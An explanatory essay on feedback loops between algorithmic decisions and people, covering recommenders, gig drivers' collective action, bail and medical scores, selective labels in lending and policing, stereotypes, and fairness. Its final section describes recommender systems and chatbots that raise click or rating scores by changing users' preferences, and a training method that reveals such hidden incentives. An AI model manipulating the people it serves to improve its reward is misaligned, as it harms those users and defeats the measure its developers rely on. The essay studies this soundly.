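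There is some evidence that real recommenders treat people's responses to temporary circumstances as lasting preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial content. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, although they weren't trying to train it, and their feeds and engagement remained different afterwards.

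### Drivers who learn the rules

Drivers have more at stake than music listeners. Cen and colleagues mention Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides they would once have accepted, because they have learned that the algorithm doesn't penalise them for it. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before planes landed. When the apps registered a shortage and raised fares, the drivers switched them back on.

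Social media users often change their behavior to avoid a penalty. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which users used coded language to get past moderation, or switched accounts after the platform had quietly stopped showing their posts to others. A platform that treats these posts and accounts as ordinary data will learn less about the people it moderates most.

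The airport trick works only if enough drivers join in. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) models this kind of coordination in general. In the model, a group making up a share α of a platform's users agrees to change its data in the same way, so that the platform's algorithm learns what the group wants.

Suppose a freelancing site has 100,000 profiles, and 1,000 workers agree to put an unusual character in their profiles and list the same well-paid occupation. If one in a thousand of the other profiles already contains the character, the site's model is trained on those 99 profiles plus the group's 1,000, and it learns to associate the character with the occupation. If one in twenty of the other profiles already contained it, those 4,950 profiles would outnumber the group's almost five to one and obscure the association.

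For a model that fits its data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least

1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

where ξ is the share of ordinary profiles that already contain the signal. With α = 0.01 and ξ = 0.001, this is 0.90. A small group can therefore have a large effect if it picks something rare. When the researchers trained a language model on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, changing fewer than 1 per cent of them was enough to largely control what the model predicted for résumés with the signal.

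Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner simulated fans adding a little-known artist's song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01 per cent of the data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as a typical song that appeared equally often. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that one altered playlist has little effect, and that other users' recommendations stay largely the same. No streaming service took part in these tests, and a service that noticed the pattern could filter it out.

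Around 2021, DoorDash drivers in the United States started a campaign called #DeclineNow, agreeing to refuse low-paying orders. When a driver refuses an order, the platform offers it to others for slightly more. Dorothee Sigg, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner modelled the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024) and found that, in their model, it always raises drivers' average pay. But a driver who refuses a $4 order may see another driver take it for $5. Joining therefore benefits an individual driver only if there aren't many more drivers than orders. Otherwise, the driver does better by accepting low-paying orders while others refuse them.

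Joining in can also be risky. According to *FareShare* (2025), ride-hailing platforms may restrict the accounts of drivers with low acceptance rates or ratings, so a driver who refuses too many orders could lose the work altogether. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) therefore looks for ways a group can estimate its effect before anyone changes their data. Estimating this is harder when several groups act at once, which *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) describes as the usual situation. That paper shows how each group can calculate a guaranteed minimum effect while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

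### Judges and doctors who receive a score

A judge or doctor who receives a score has to decide how far to trust it, although the defendant or patient bears most of the harm if that decision is wrong. Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no call in 80 out of 100 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 20 cases chosen no better than at random. On average, she reverses 16 right calls and 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right decisions. Her overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks.

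Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail, and has made release without a money bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges would have released 90 per cent of defendants immediately without a money bond if they had followed the recommendations, but they released only 29 per cent that way. An estimate of the law's effect based on the score alone would therefore have been far off. The share of defendants who were free before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

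Judges may have had good reasons for some of these overrides, since they can see things that the score leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions from another American court system. They estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. A court that banned overrides would lose some good decisions along with many bad ones, and it may not know in advance which judges will do better than the algorithm.

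A recommendation can also change how much blame a judge faces for a mistake. Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond the effect of the information in the score. Albright's explanation is that if someone they release commits a violent crime, judges can point out that the system recommended release. If that is right, a judge may follow the recommendation without thinking that it is accurate.

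In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, and a doctor who dismisses dozens of irrelevant alerts a day may dismiss an important one by habit. Warnings can be useful when doctors act on them. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. Response times were not assigned at random, so some of this gap may reflect which patients were easier to diagnose and treat.

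Relying too much on a score is also dangerous. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. This was a laboratory test, and the researchers had planted the wrong suggestions.

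Evidence from clinics suggests that relying on AI may also weaken doctors' own skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. The patients or the workload may have changed over the same period, so the tool may not be the cause. If it is, a centre that now compares examinations with and without the tool will overestimate its benefit, because part of the difference comes from doctors having become worse at working without it.

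### Making a promise believable

In the trust game, the platform would gain from promising to return 15 if the user could believe it. A promise alone changes nothing, because the platform still prefers to keep 30 once it has the data. The platform has to make betrayal less profitable, for example by depositing 20 with a third party and forfeiting the money if it breaks its word. Betrayal then earns it only 10, so the user can trust it even if they deal only once. This works only if someone can establish that the platform broke its word.

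Audits can do this. Like a lender's checks on loan applications, they need to cover only a small share of cases if the penalty is large enough. An audit for the drivers can start with their own records. *FareShare* describes a tool that helps labour organisers estimate how much pay a driver lost when a platform wrongly closed her account. Lawyers also used the drivers' data to cross-check what the platforms told them in arbitration.

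Cen and colleagues suggest two changes that would give people fewer reasons to strategize. A platform could offer several algorithms, so that a user who sometimes wants comedies and sometimes dramas can switch algorithms instead of keeping two accounts. It could also make it easy for users to report that it has misunderstood their preferences. Without such reports, a platform that models only one taste per user might recommend films that are half comedy and half drama to someone who likes only pure versions of each.

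These changes help more when a platform wants to serve its users but misreads them than when it profits from something they would refuse. Cen and colleagues accept that some platforms have little reason to earn trust, for example because their users are unlikely to leave. They also point out that removing users' reasons to strategize isn't enough, because nobody can gain by gaming a service that recommends only videos everyone dislikes. They therefore call a platform trustworthy only if users have no reason to strategize and honest users get at least some minimum benefit.

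Disclosure can help applicants game a decision rule, but it also makes a platform's conduct easier to check. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) built a model around the cost of checking. They object that the usual trust game equates trust with handing something over, and they instead define trust as checking less often. In the model, users deal repeatedly with AI developers, who can build safe or unsafe systems. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some check what the developer does and stop using an unsafe system. The last group includes users who check every time until they have seen several safe rounds in a row, and only occasionally after that.

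In one of their settings, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but an average of only 0.39 per round from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first of ten rounds. On these figures, a developer earns more by being safe if more than about 11 per cent of users check. Users who check therefore protect those who don't, but checking has a cost, so when systems are safe each user would rather leave it to someone else.

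In the simulations, developers became safe when checks cost little, even though the penalty was much smaller than the cost of safety. When checks cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles as users relaxed, developers took advantage, and users became vigilant again. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and users eventually gave up on the systems. Simulated users who learned by trial and error kept developers safe at somewhat higher checking costs, mainly because some of them kept checking.

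If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, a market in which everyone adopts and every system is safe can sustain itself without any checking. But if unsafe systems do users net harm, a market in which nobody adopts and every system is unsafe is also stable, however high the penalty, because users don't want to try unsafe systems and developers without users don't want to pay for safety. Bashir and colleagues find that users who adjust their checking based on experience can affect which outcome a market reaches.

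Their model treats the regulator as a fixed penalty and all developers as equally easy to check. Related models treat regulators as players with their own interests. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and in one version users can see the regulators' reputation before deciding whether to trust a system. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who inform users but also look after their own interests. It cites earlier work by the same group in which safe development required users to base their trust on how effective regulators were. All these models assume that people copy successful strategies or learn from their own results, and none of them estimates from real markets how much checking costs.

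In Bashir and colleagues' model, the penalty also applies to every unsafe developer whose system someone adopts, even if no user checks. A real regulator has to find the unsafe systems first. If it finds one in five, the fine has to be more than 2.5, rather than 0.5, to make safety more profitable without any help from users.

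## Feedback between successive decisions

A lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so its next model depends on which applicants the last one approved, even if borrowers themselves don't change. Borrowers' circumstances do change, however, because repaying a loan this year makes it easier to get one next year, and defaulting makes it harder.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

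Researchers use the term selective labels for outcomes that exist only for the cases a decision-maker chose to accept or inspect. Such labels can leave the overall rate of an outcome very uncertain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. LendingClub made no loans to people with credit scores below 660, although 46 per cent of the applications came from them. About 16 per cent of the loans ended in default. The records alone can't show where the default rate among all applicants would fall between 2 per cent, if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 89 per cent, if all of them would have. To estimate the default risk of an applicant with a score of 600, an analyst has to assume that the pattern above 660 continues below it.

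*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research which found that testing credit models only on accepted applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair the models are for applicants as a whole.

Retraining can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which every applicant would repay. A tenth of the applicants have a feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model has one parameter, θ, which can't be negative. A larger θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for the first group and lowers it for the second. If the model is trained on everybody's outcomes, the best θ is 0, which gives both groups a 50 per cent chance. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only the first group, sees them all repay, and so raises θ as far as it can. If the maximum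 is 3, the model then gives the first group a 95 per cent chance of repaying and the second a 5 per cent chance. The model is deliberately crude, since it can't give both groups a high forecast. Still, the lender has moved as far as possible from the stable model, θ = 0, even though no applicant responded to the model's decisions.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method. The lender sets the lowest and highest plausible repayment rates for each kind of refused applicant and trains against something close to the worst case in that range. This keeps each retrained model within a known distance of the model the lender would have trained on complete data. The distance grows with the number of refusals and the width of the ranges, so the method works well only if the lender already knows something about the applicants it refuses.

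*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem is harder when a person made the earlier decisions, because that person may have seen things that are not in the data. Suppose a judge deals with 100 defendants who have identical records, and detains 40 of them because of how they behaved in court. Of the 60 she releases, 6 commit another crime. A model trained on her cases will estimate a 10 per cent risk for anyone with that record. If 30 per cent of the 40 she detained would have reoffended, a court that released all 100 because of the model's estimate would see 18 reoffend instead of the 10 it expected.

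Selective labels can also hide unfairness. If a lender accepts 80 of 100 sound borrowers in one group and 40 of 100 in another, it sees those 80 and 40 people repay but doesn't learn that the 20 and 60 it rejected would have repaid too. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls measuring disparities only among accepted people the naive approach. One alternative is to predict the missing outcomes and include them, but the measured fairness then depends on how accurate those predictions are.

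Some systems record their own refusals as bad outcomes. In the 2010s, the British immigration authorities used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red according to past visa breaches. According to the Actuaries Institute's *Beware the algorithmic feedback loop*, updates to the tool counted negative immigration decisions as breaches. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants from one country would commit a breach, and officers refuse 20 out of 100 at random. Four of the 80 they admit commit a breach, so the tool records 24 breaches, including the 20 refusals. If officers refuse 24 of the next 100, it will record about 28. If they keep matching refusals to the recorded rate, they will eventually refuse almost everyone. The government dropped the tool in 2020, facing possible legal challenges over its use of nationality.

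### Patrols that follow past discoveries

Police patrols also produce selective labels, because officers discover crimes mainly where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn model from probability theory.

In an urn model of policing, a force has one officer and two districts. The urn contains a red ball for each crime discovered in the first district and a black ball for each crime discovered in the second. Each morning the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of past discoveries.

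Suppose both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer makes the first discovery in the first district, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the first district now gets two patrols in three. It will then produce, on average, two discoveries in three, the same proportion as in the urn, so nothing moves the split back towards half. As the balls accumulate, each new one changes the split less, and it settles at a level that depends on chance early discoveries.

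In the long run, the first district's share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If there is one ball for each district at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50 per cent chance that one district ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols. If the force starts with 60 old records from one district and 40 from the other, the long-run split will be about 60 to 40, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, even though the districts are identical.

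The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If an officer discovers a crime on 11 per cent of visits to the first district and 10 per cent of visits to the second, equal patrols produce 11 discoveries in the first for every 10 in the second. The first district then gets slightly more patrols, which increase its lead. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share of patrols tends to 100 per cent. Their standard for a good allocation is patrols in proportion to crime, which would give the first district 52.4 per cent.

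The proof concerns the very long run. Ignoring chance, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would need billions of discoveries before nine patrols in ten went to the first district. A system that uses only recent discoveries gets there much sooner. If the force looked only at last month's discoveries, the ratio between the districts would grow by 10 per cent a month and reach about nine to one after 23 months.

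Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding a larger share of discoveries from districts the force visits more often. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in the first district and 100 in the second, and makes 99 and 10 discoveries. The force keeps a tenth of the first district's discoveries, about 9.9, and nine tenths of the second's, which is 9. The ratio is now 11 to 10, which matches the ratio of discoveries per day in the two districts. A force can filter its records this way without changing its forecasting software, but it can't correct for a district it never visits.

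Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since people can call the police regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally in the example and residents report crimes at the true rates, the first district's share settles at 53.6 per cent, only about one percentage point too high. In reality, people report crimes much less in some areas than in others. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if the records don't follow the true crime rates.

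### Oakland and Los Angeles

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested a forecasting algorithm on police records from Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). The algorithm came from PredPol, a company that sold forecasts to American police forces. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the crime forecast for that place.

To estimate where drug crime happened in Oakland, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's make-up. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. However, two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

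Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols mainly to places that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The gap between predicted crime in the targeted places and elsewhere then grew steadily. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

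No police officer followed these forecasts, and The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study involved no actual PredPol predictions. PredPol told the news site Mic that it left drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Another objection was that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which the article had described in simplified terms.

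*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports evidence from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. An algorithm that Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers didn't know which method was used on a given day.

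The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when it did not. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes the algorithm chose, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 per cent in the algorithm's boxes against 14.9 per cent in the others.

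This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to an algorithm's did not immediately change who was arrested. It can't show that either map was fair, since the analysts may have had the same biases as the records. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. It lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, and days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analyst. Patrols under both contributed to the same crime records, so any gradual distortion of those records would have affected both. The algorithm also relied on crimes reported mostly by victims, for which the urn model predicts the weakest loop. The two studies are therefore compatible. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a force forecasts arrests or crimes that officers can choose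 whether to pursue.

### The price of finding out

A decision-maker can fill the gaps in its data by sometimes going against its own rule, which computer scientists call exploration. For example, an officer who visited a random district each day would soon learn the true crime rates, and a lender could accept some applicants at random.

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 20 per cent of applicants with a score of 570 will default. If the lender lends each of them £1,000 and is due £1,100 back, it would lose an average of £120 per loan, so a trial of 100 loans to randomly chosen applicants with that score would lose £12,000 if the model is right. If their true default rate is 8 per cent, the lender would gain an average of £12 per loan. If the lender sees a one in ten chance of this and otherwise trusts the model, the trial would cost £10,680 on average, and the lender would need about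 8,900 later applicants with that score to expect to recover the money. A large bank might run the trial, but a small one would be better off without it. The calculation leaves out the applicants who would repay, who would gain from the trial but have no say in whether it happens.

Lending to people just below the cutoff is cheaper, at £32 a loan for scores from 580 to 599, but the lender learns little about those at 570. A lender can also favour applicants it is uncertain about, since they might turn out much better than expected. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this approach on a large company's past job applications in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). Their algorithm picked a stronger and more diverse group of candidates for interview than the company's recruiters had. A standard algorithm also picked stronger candidates but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

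In a field experiment in South Africa, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman persuaded a consumer lender to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. They report in *Expanding Credit Access* (2010) that the extra loans seem to have been profitable, so the lender's old rule had probably been too strict.

Exploration is harder to defend when a mistake can seriously harm someone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, mention deciding bail by coin toss as an example. Few people would want a court to release a dangerous defendant, or jail a harmless one, to improve its data. The Actuaries Institute recommends keeping a control group, ideally a random one, for models that rank risks or set priorities. It also recommends using algorithms less where a bad prediction would do serious harm.

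### Where a decision can feed back

Missing outcomes are only one way a decision affects later ones. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision changes. They checked the list against 27 papers on the subject.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Bias it can affect |
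|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | People from a group with many refusals stop applying | The data under-represent some people |
| Individual | The person's real qualities | A loan pays for training that raises earnings | Past treatment leaves real differences between groups |
| Feature | What the model observes | Repayment raises the credit score | Features measure some people's qualities badly |
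| Outcome | The result itself | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Outcomes measure some people's qualities badly |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender sees repayment only on loans it made | The data under-represent some people |

Pagan and colleagues' classification of feedback loops also covers gaming and deliberate improvement. They call a loop adversarial if people react strategically to the decisions, with or without harmful intent.

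One lending decision can set off all five loops, but a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, accepting a few applicants at random fills the gaps in the training data but provides no information about people who have given up applying. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform where users who didn't receive a recommendation left, and new users joined in proportion to each group's current share. One group fell from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89. Even with perfect data on the remaining users, the platform could still have had little information about those who had left.

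### When a loan leaves the borrower worse off

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied what lending does to borrowers' later prospects. They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and that defaulting takes away 150. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises a borrower's expected credit score only if p, her probability of repaying, is more than two thirds. A borrower with a 50 per cent chance of repaying loses 37.5 points on average, so approving her makes it harder for her to borrow again.

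Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. The lender approves the safest first.

| People approved | Average change in score across all 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 75 | +6.8 |
| 100 | −2.6 |

A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when a borrower has an 80 per cent chance of repaying. To maximise profit, it would approve only the first 20 people. Approving 50 would help the group more, but approving 75 would help it less than approving 20, and approving everyone would lower the group's average score.

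This matters for rules meant to protect disadvantaged groups. One rule, demographic parity, requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. If the disadvantaged group is small, the lender will mostly comply by raising that group's approval rate to match the majority's, possibly past the point where lending helps the group. Another, equal opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It often raises the disadvantaged group's approval rate by less, but in some populations it lowers that rate below what a lender would choose without any rule.

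Liu and colleagues applied both rules to a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule did harm, because the bank was so strict with everybody that equal approval rates still left out the riskiest borrowers. A lender that asks for £1,100 back on £1,000 faces this ten-to-one ratio, since it earns £100 if the loan is repaid and loses £1,000 if it isn't. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 91 per cent, so it refuses many people who would, on average, gain from a loan.

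The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the study covers a single round of lending. It also treats refusal as harmless and judges borrowers' welfare by their credit scores alone. In Karlan and Zinman's experiment, people who got a second chance at a loan were better off over the following months on a wide range of measures, even though the interest rate was about 200 per cent a year. That is consistent with the two-thirds rule, because the lender chose applicants it had narrowly rejected. The result suggests that some lenders stop well short of the point where loans begin to do harm.

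*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* extends the same model to repeat borrowers. The lender in the earlier example loses an average of £32 on each loan to applicants who score between 580 and 599, because 12 per cent of them default. But suppose it refuses further loans to those who default, and those who repay return a year later with a default rate of 5 per cent. The lender then earns an average of £45 on each second loan, or about £40 for every first loan it made, which more than covers the initial loss. This works only if the borrowers who repay don't take their improved scores to a rival.

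The researchers simulated this with American credit scores, assuming that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. A lender interested only in immediate profit set a cutoff of about 655 for Black applicants. Once borrowers had returned, for every cutoff between about 580 and 655, some lower cutoff was better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. The gain disappeared when the lender pursued equality partly by refusing more white applicants, who were the large majority.

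They also found that accuracy can mislead decision-makers who judge themselves by it. In one simulation, scores could only fall. Accepting more people who would probably default left those borrowers worse off, with lower scores, which made the lender more accurate when it refused them the next time.

### Employers who expect too little

In the lending examples, people's prospects change because of what happens to them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) that an employer's expectations can also change people's prospects by influencing their choices. If workers think an employer will doubt them whatever they do, they have less reason to train. The employer then finds few trained workers and concludes that its doubts were right.

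Suppose a good job is worth £10,000 to a worker. Training costs £2,000 for 30 per cent of workers, £6,000 for 50 per cent and £10,000 for the rest. The employer can't see who has trained, so it gives a test. Trained workers pass 40 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The employer gains £10,000 from hiring a trained worker and loses £30,000 from hiring an untrained one, so it hires someone only if the chance that they have trained is at least 75 per cent.

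An employer that expects 80 per cent of workers to be trained will hire people with unclear results, because 92 per cent of those people are trained. A trained worker is then certain of a job, while an untrained one has a 20 per cent chance. Training is worth £8,000, so everyone whose training costs £2,000 or £6,000 trains, and 80 per cent of workers are trained.

If the employer expects only 30 per cent of workers to be trained, it estimates that 56 per cent of those with unclear results are trained, and rejects them. Training then raises a worker's chance of a job from zero to 40 per cent, which is worth £4,000. Only those who can train for £2,000 do so, and 30 per cent of workers are trained, as the employer expected.

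Both situations are equilibria. There can be more than one because the employer's optimism and the workers' training reinforce each other. A more optimistic employer gives workers a stronger reason to train, and more trained workers justify the optimism. Two groups with the same abilities and costs can therefore end up in different equilibria. A model fitted to the hiring records, with each applicant's group as an input, would predict accurately for both groups.

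Exploration doesn't solve this problem. If the employer hired a random sample of people with unclear results from the second group, it would find that 56 per cent of them had trained, as it expected, and it would lose about £7,500 per hire. To reach the better equilibrium, it would have to relax its standard for the whole group and convince workers that the change would last.

Coate and Loury asked whether a law requiring equal hiring rates could force the change. It might, but it might also leave the stereotype in place. In the example, the employer hires 84 per cent of the first group. If the second group is a tenth of all workers and 30 per cent of them have trained, the employer's cheapest way to comply is to hire most of those who fail the test. An untrained worker from that group then has a 77 per cent chance of a job, so training is worth only about £2,300. As a result, 30 per cent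 train, and the employer still believes the group is less qualified.

The best field evidence for this kind of loop comes from a French supermarket chain. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (2017), Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente compared new cashiers on days when they happened to work under different managers. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly when their managers were more biased against minorities, so the bias lowered the performance by which the chain would later judge them. The study measured effort from one shift to the next, but not decisions about training, which may take years to respond.

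### Fairness when behaviour responds

In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved that two popular standards of fairness usually conflict. Error-rate balance requires a model to be as accurate for good cases in one group as in another, and likewise for bad cases. Predictive parity requires the people who receive favourable decisions to turn out well at the same rate in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 people in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. In both groups, a lender approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are balanced. But 95 per cent of the people it approves in the first group repay, compared with 82 per cent in the second. Unless its predictions are perfect, the lender can't satisfy both standards while the groups repay at different rates.

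The proofs take those repayment rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people choose how to behave based on how a system will treat them. The decision-maker first equalises the error rates by adding some randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the stakes for each group, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups behave alike. Because behaviour and error rates are then the same, a favourable decision means the same thing in both groups.

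However, two people may now receive the same decision with different consequences, such as a £500 fine for one and an £800 fine for the other. Penn and Patty compare this with means-tested benefits and income-based fines, which many countries accept. That comparison would not justify a fine that depended on race. They show that the stakes can also be equal in a broad range of cases, but not in all.

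How long the unequal treatment must last depends on why the groups differ. Penn and Patty assume that some differences are permanent. In the hiring example, the groups differ only in what the employer expects of them, so a temporary measure would be enough. If a subsidy made the job worth £16,000 to the second group, training would be worth £6,400 to them even under the strict standard, and 80 per cent would train. The employer would then have good reason to hire people with unclear results, and the subsidy could end because training would be worth £8,000 without it.

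Some evidence suggests that temporary measures can have lasting effects. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller studied American workplaces that had to follow affirmative-action rules while they held federal contracts. Five years after the rules first applied to a workplace, they had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing even after the rules no longer applied. Miller attributes this partly to employers getting better at screening applicants because of the rules, which would have still helped them after the contracts ended. That explanation is closer to filling a gap in the employer's data than to the change in workers' incentives that Coate and Loury describe, but the hiring figures alone can't distinguish between the two.

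## Systems rewarded for changing the people they serve

A lender that refuses someone a loan may change that person's prospects, but it gains nothing from the change itself. Recommender systems and chatbots can gain from changing people, because their developers often train them to get a response from users, such as clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise its score on these measures by giving people more of what they like or by making people easier to please, and the score does not show which of the two happened.

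A change in users' preferences may be harmless, as when a viewer in kkulkarni's *The Human-Machine Game* learns about umami from a Netflix cooking show and comes to prefer more savoury food. But training on clicks would reward a harmful change just as much.

### A two-week example

Suppose a video app shows a user ten videos a week. At first, she clicks on 6 of 10 gardening videos and 4 of 10 gossip videos. A week of gardening videos doesn't change her tastes. After a week of gossip, she wants to know what happens next, and she clicks on 9 of 10 gossip videos but only 3 of 10 gardening videos.

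A recommender that maximises each week's clicks separately shows her gardening both times and gets 6 + 6 = 12 clicks. One that maximises the total over both weeks shows her gossip both times and gets 4 + 9 = 13. It gives up two clicks in the first week to gain three in the second. To do this, the recommender only has to learn from its data that people who have watched a lot of gossip click more later, which doesn't require any concept of taste.

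The result depends on the system's horizon, which is how far ahead it counts rewards. If a week of gossip raised her gossip clicks only to 7, showing gossip would earn fewer clicks over two weeks (11 against 12), the same number over three and more over four. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), for simple cases in which a change of taste is permanent. If the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could, changing them is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

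Short horizons also cause problems. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system rewarded only for today's click will keep using such headlines, while one rewarded for longer-term results may stop.

### How a training method can expose the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that are supposed to ignore the future. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A recommender trained only on the next click may have a hidden incentive to change its users, and a different training method could reveal it.

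The researchers tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1. They set the learner to maximise only the current reward, so it should never cooperate. Ordinary learning algorithms behaved as expected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. The learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each learner still gave no weight to future rewards, but one that happened to cooperate for several rounds had a higher score when the learners were compared, so the procedure copied it. A developer who adopted this method only to tune a recommender could therefore change what it learns to do to users, without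 changing the score it maximises.

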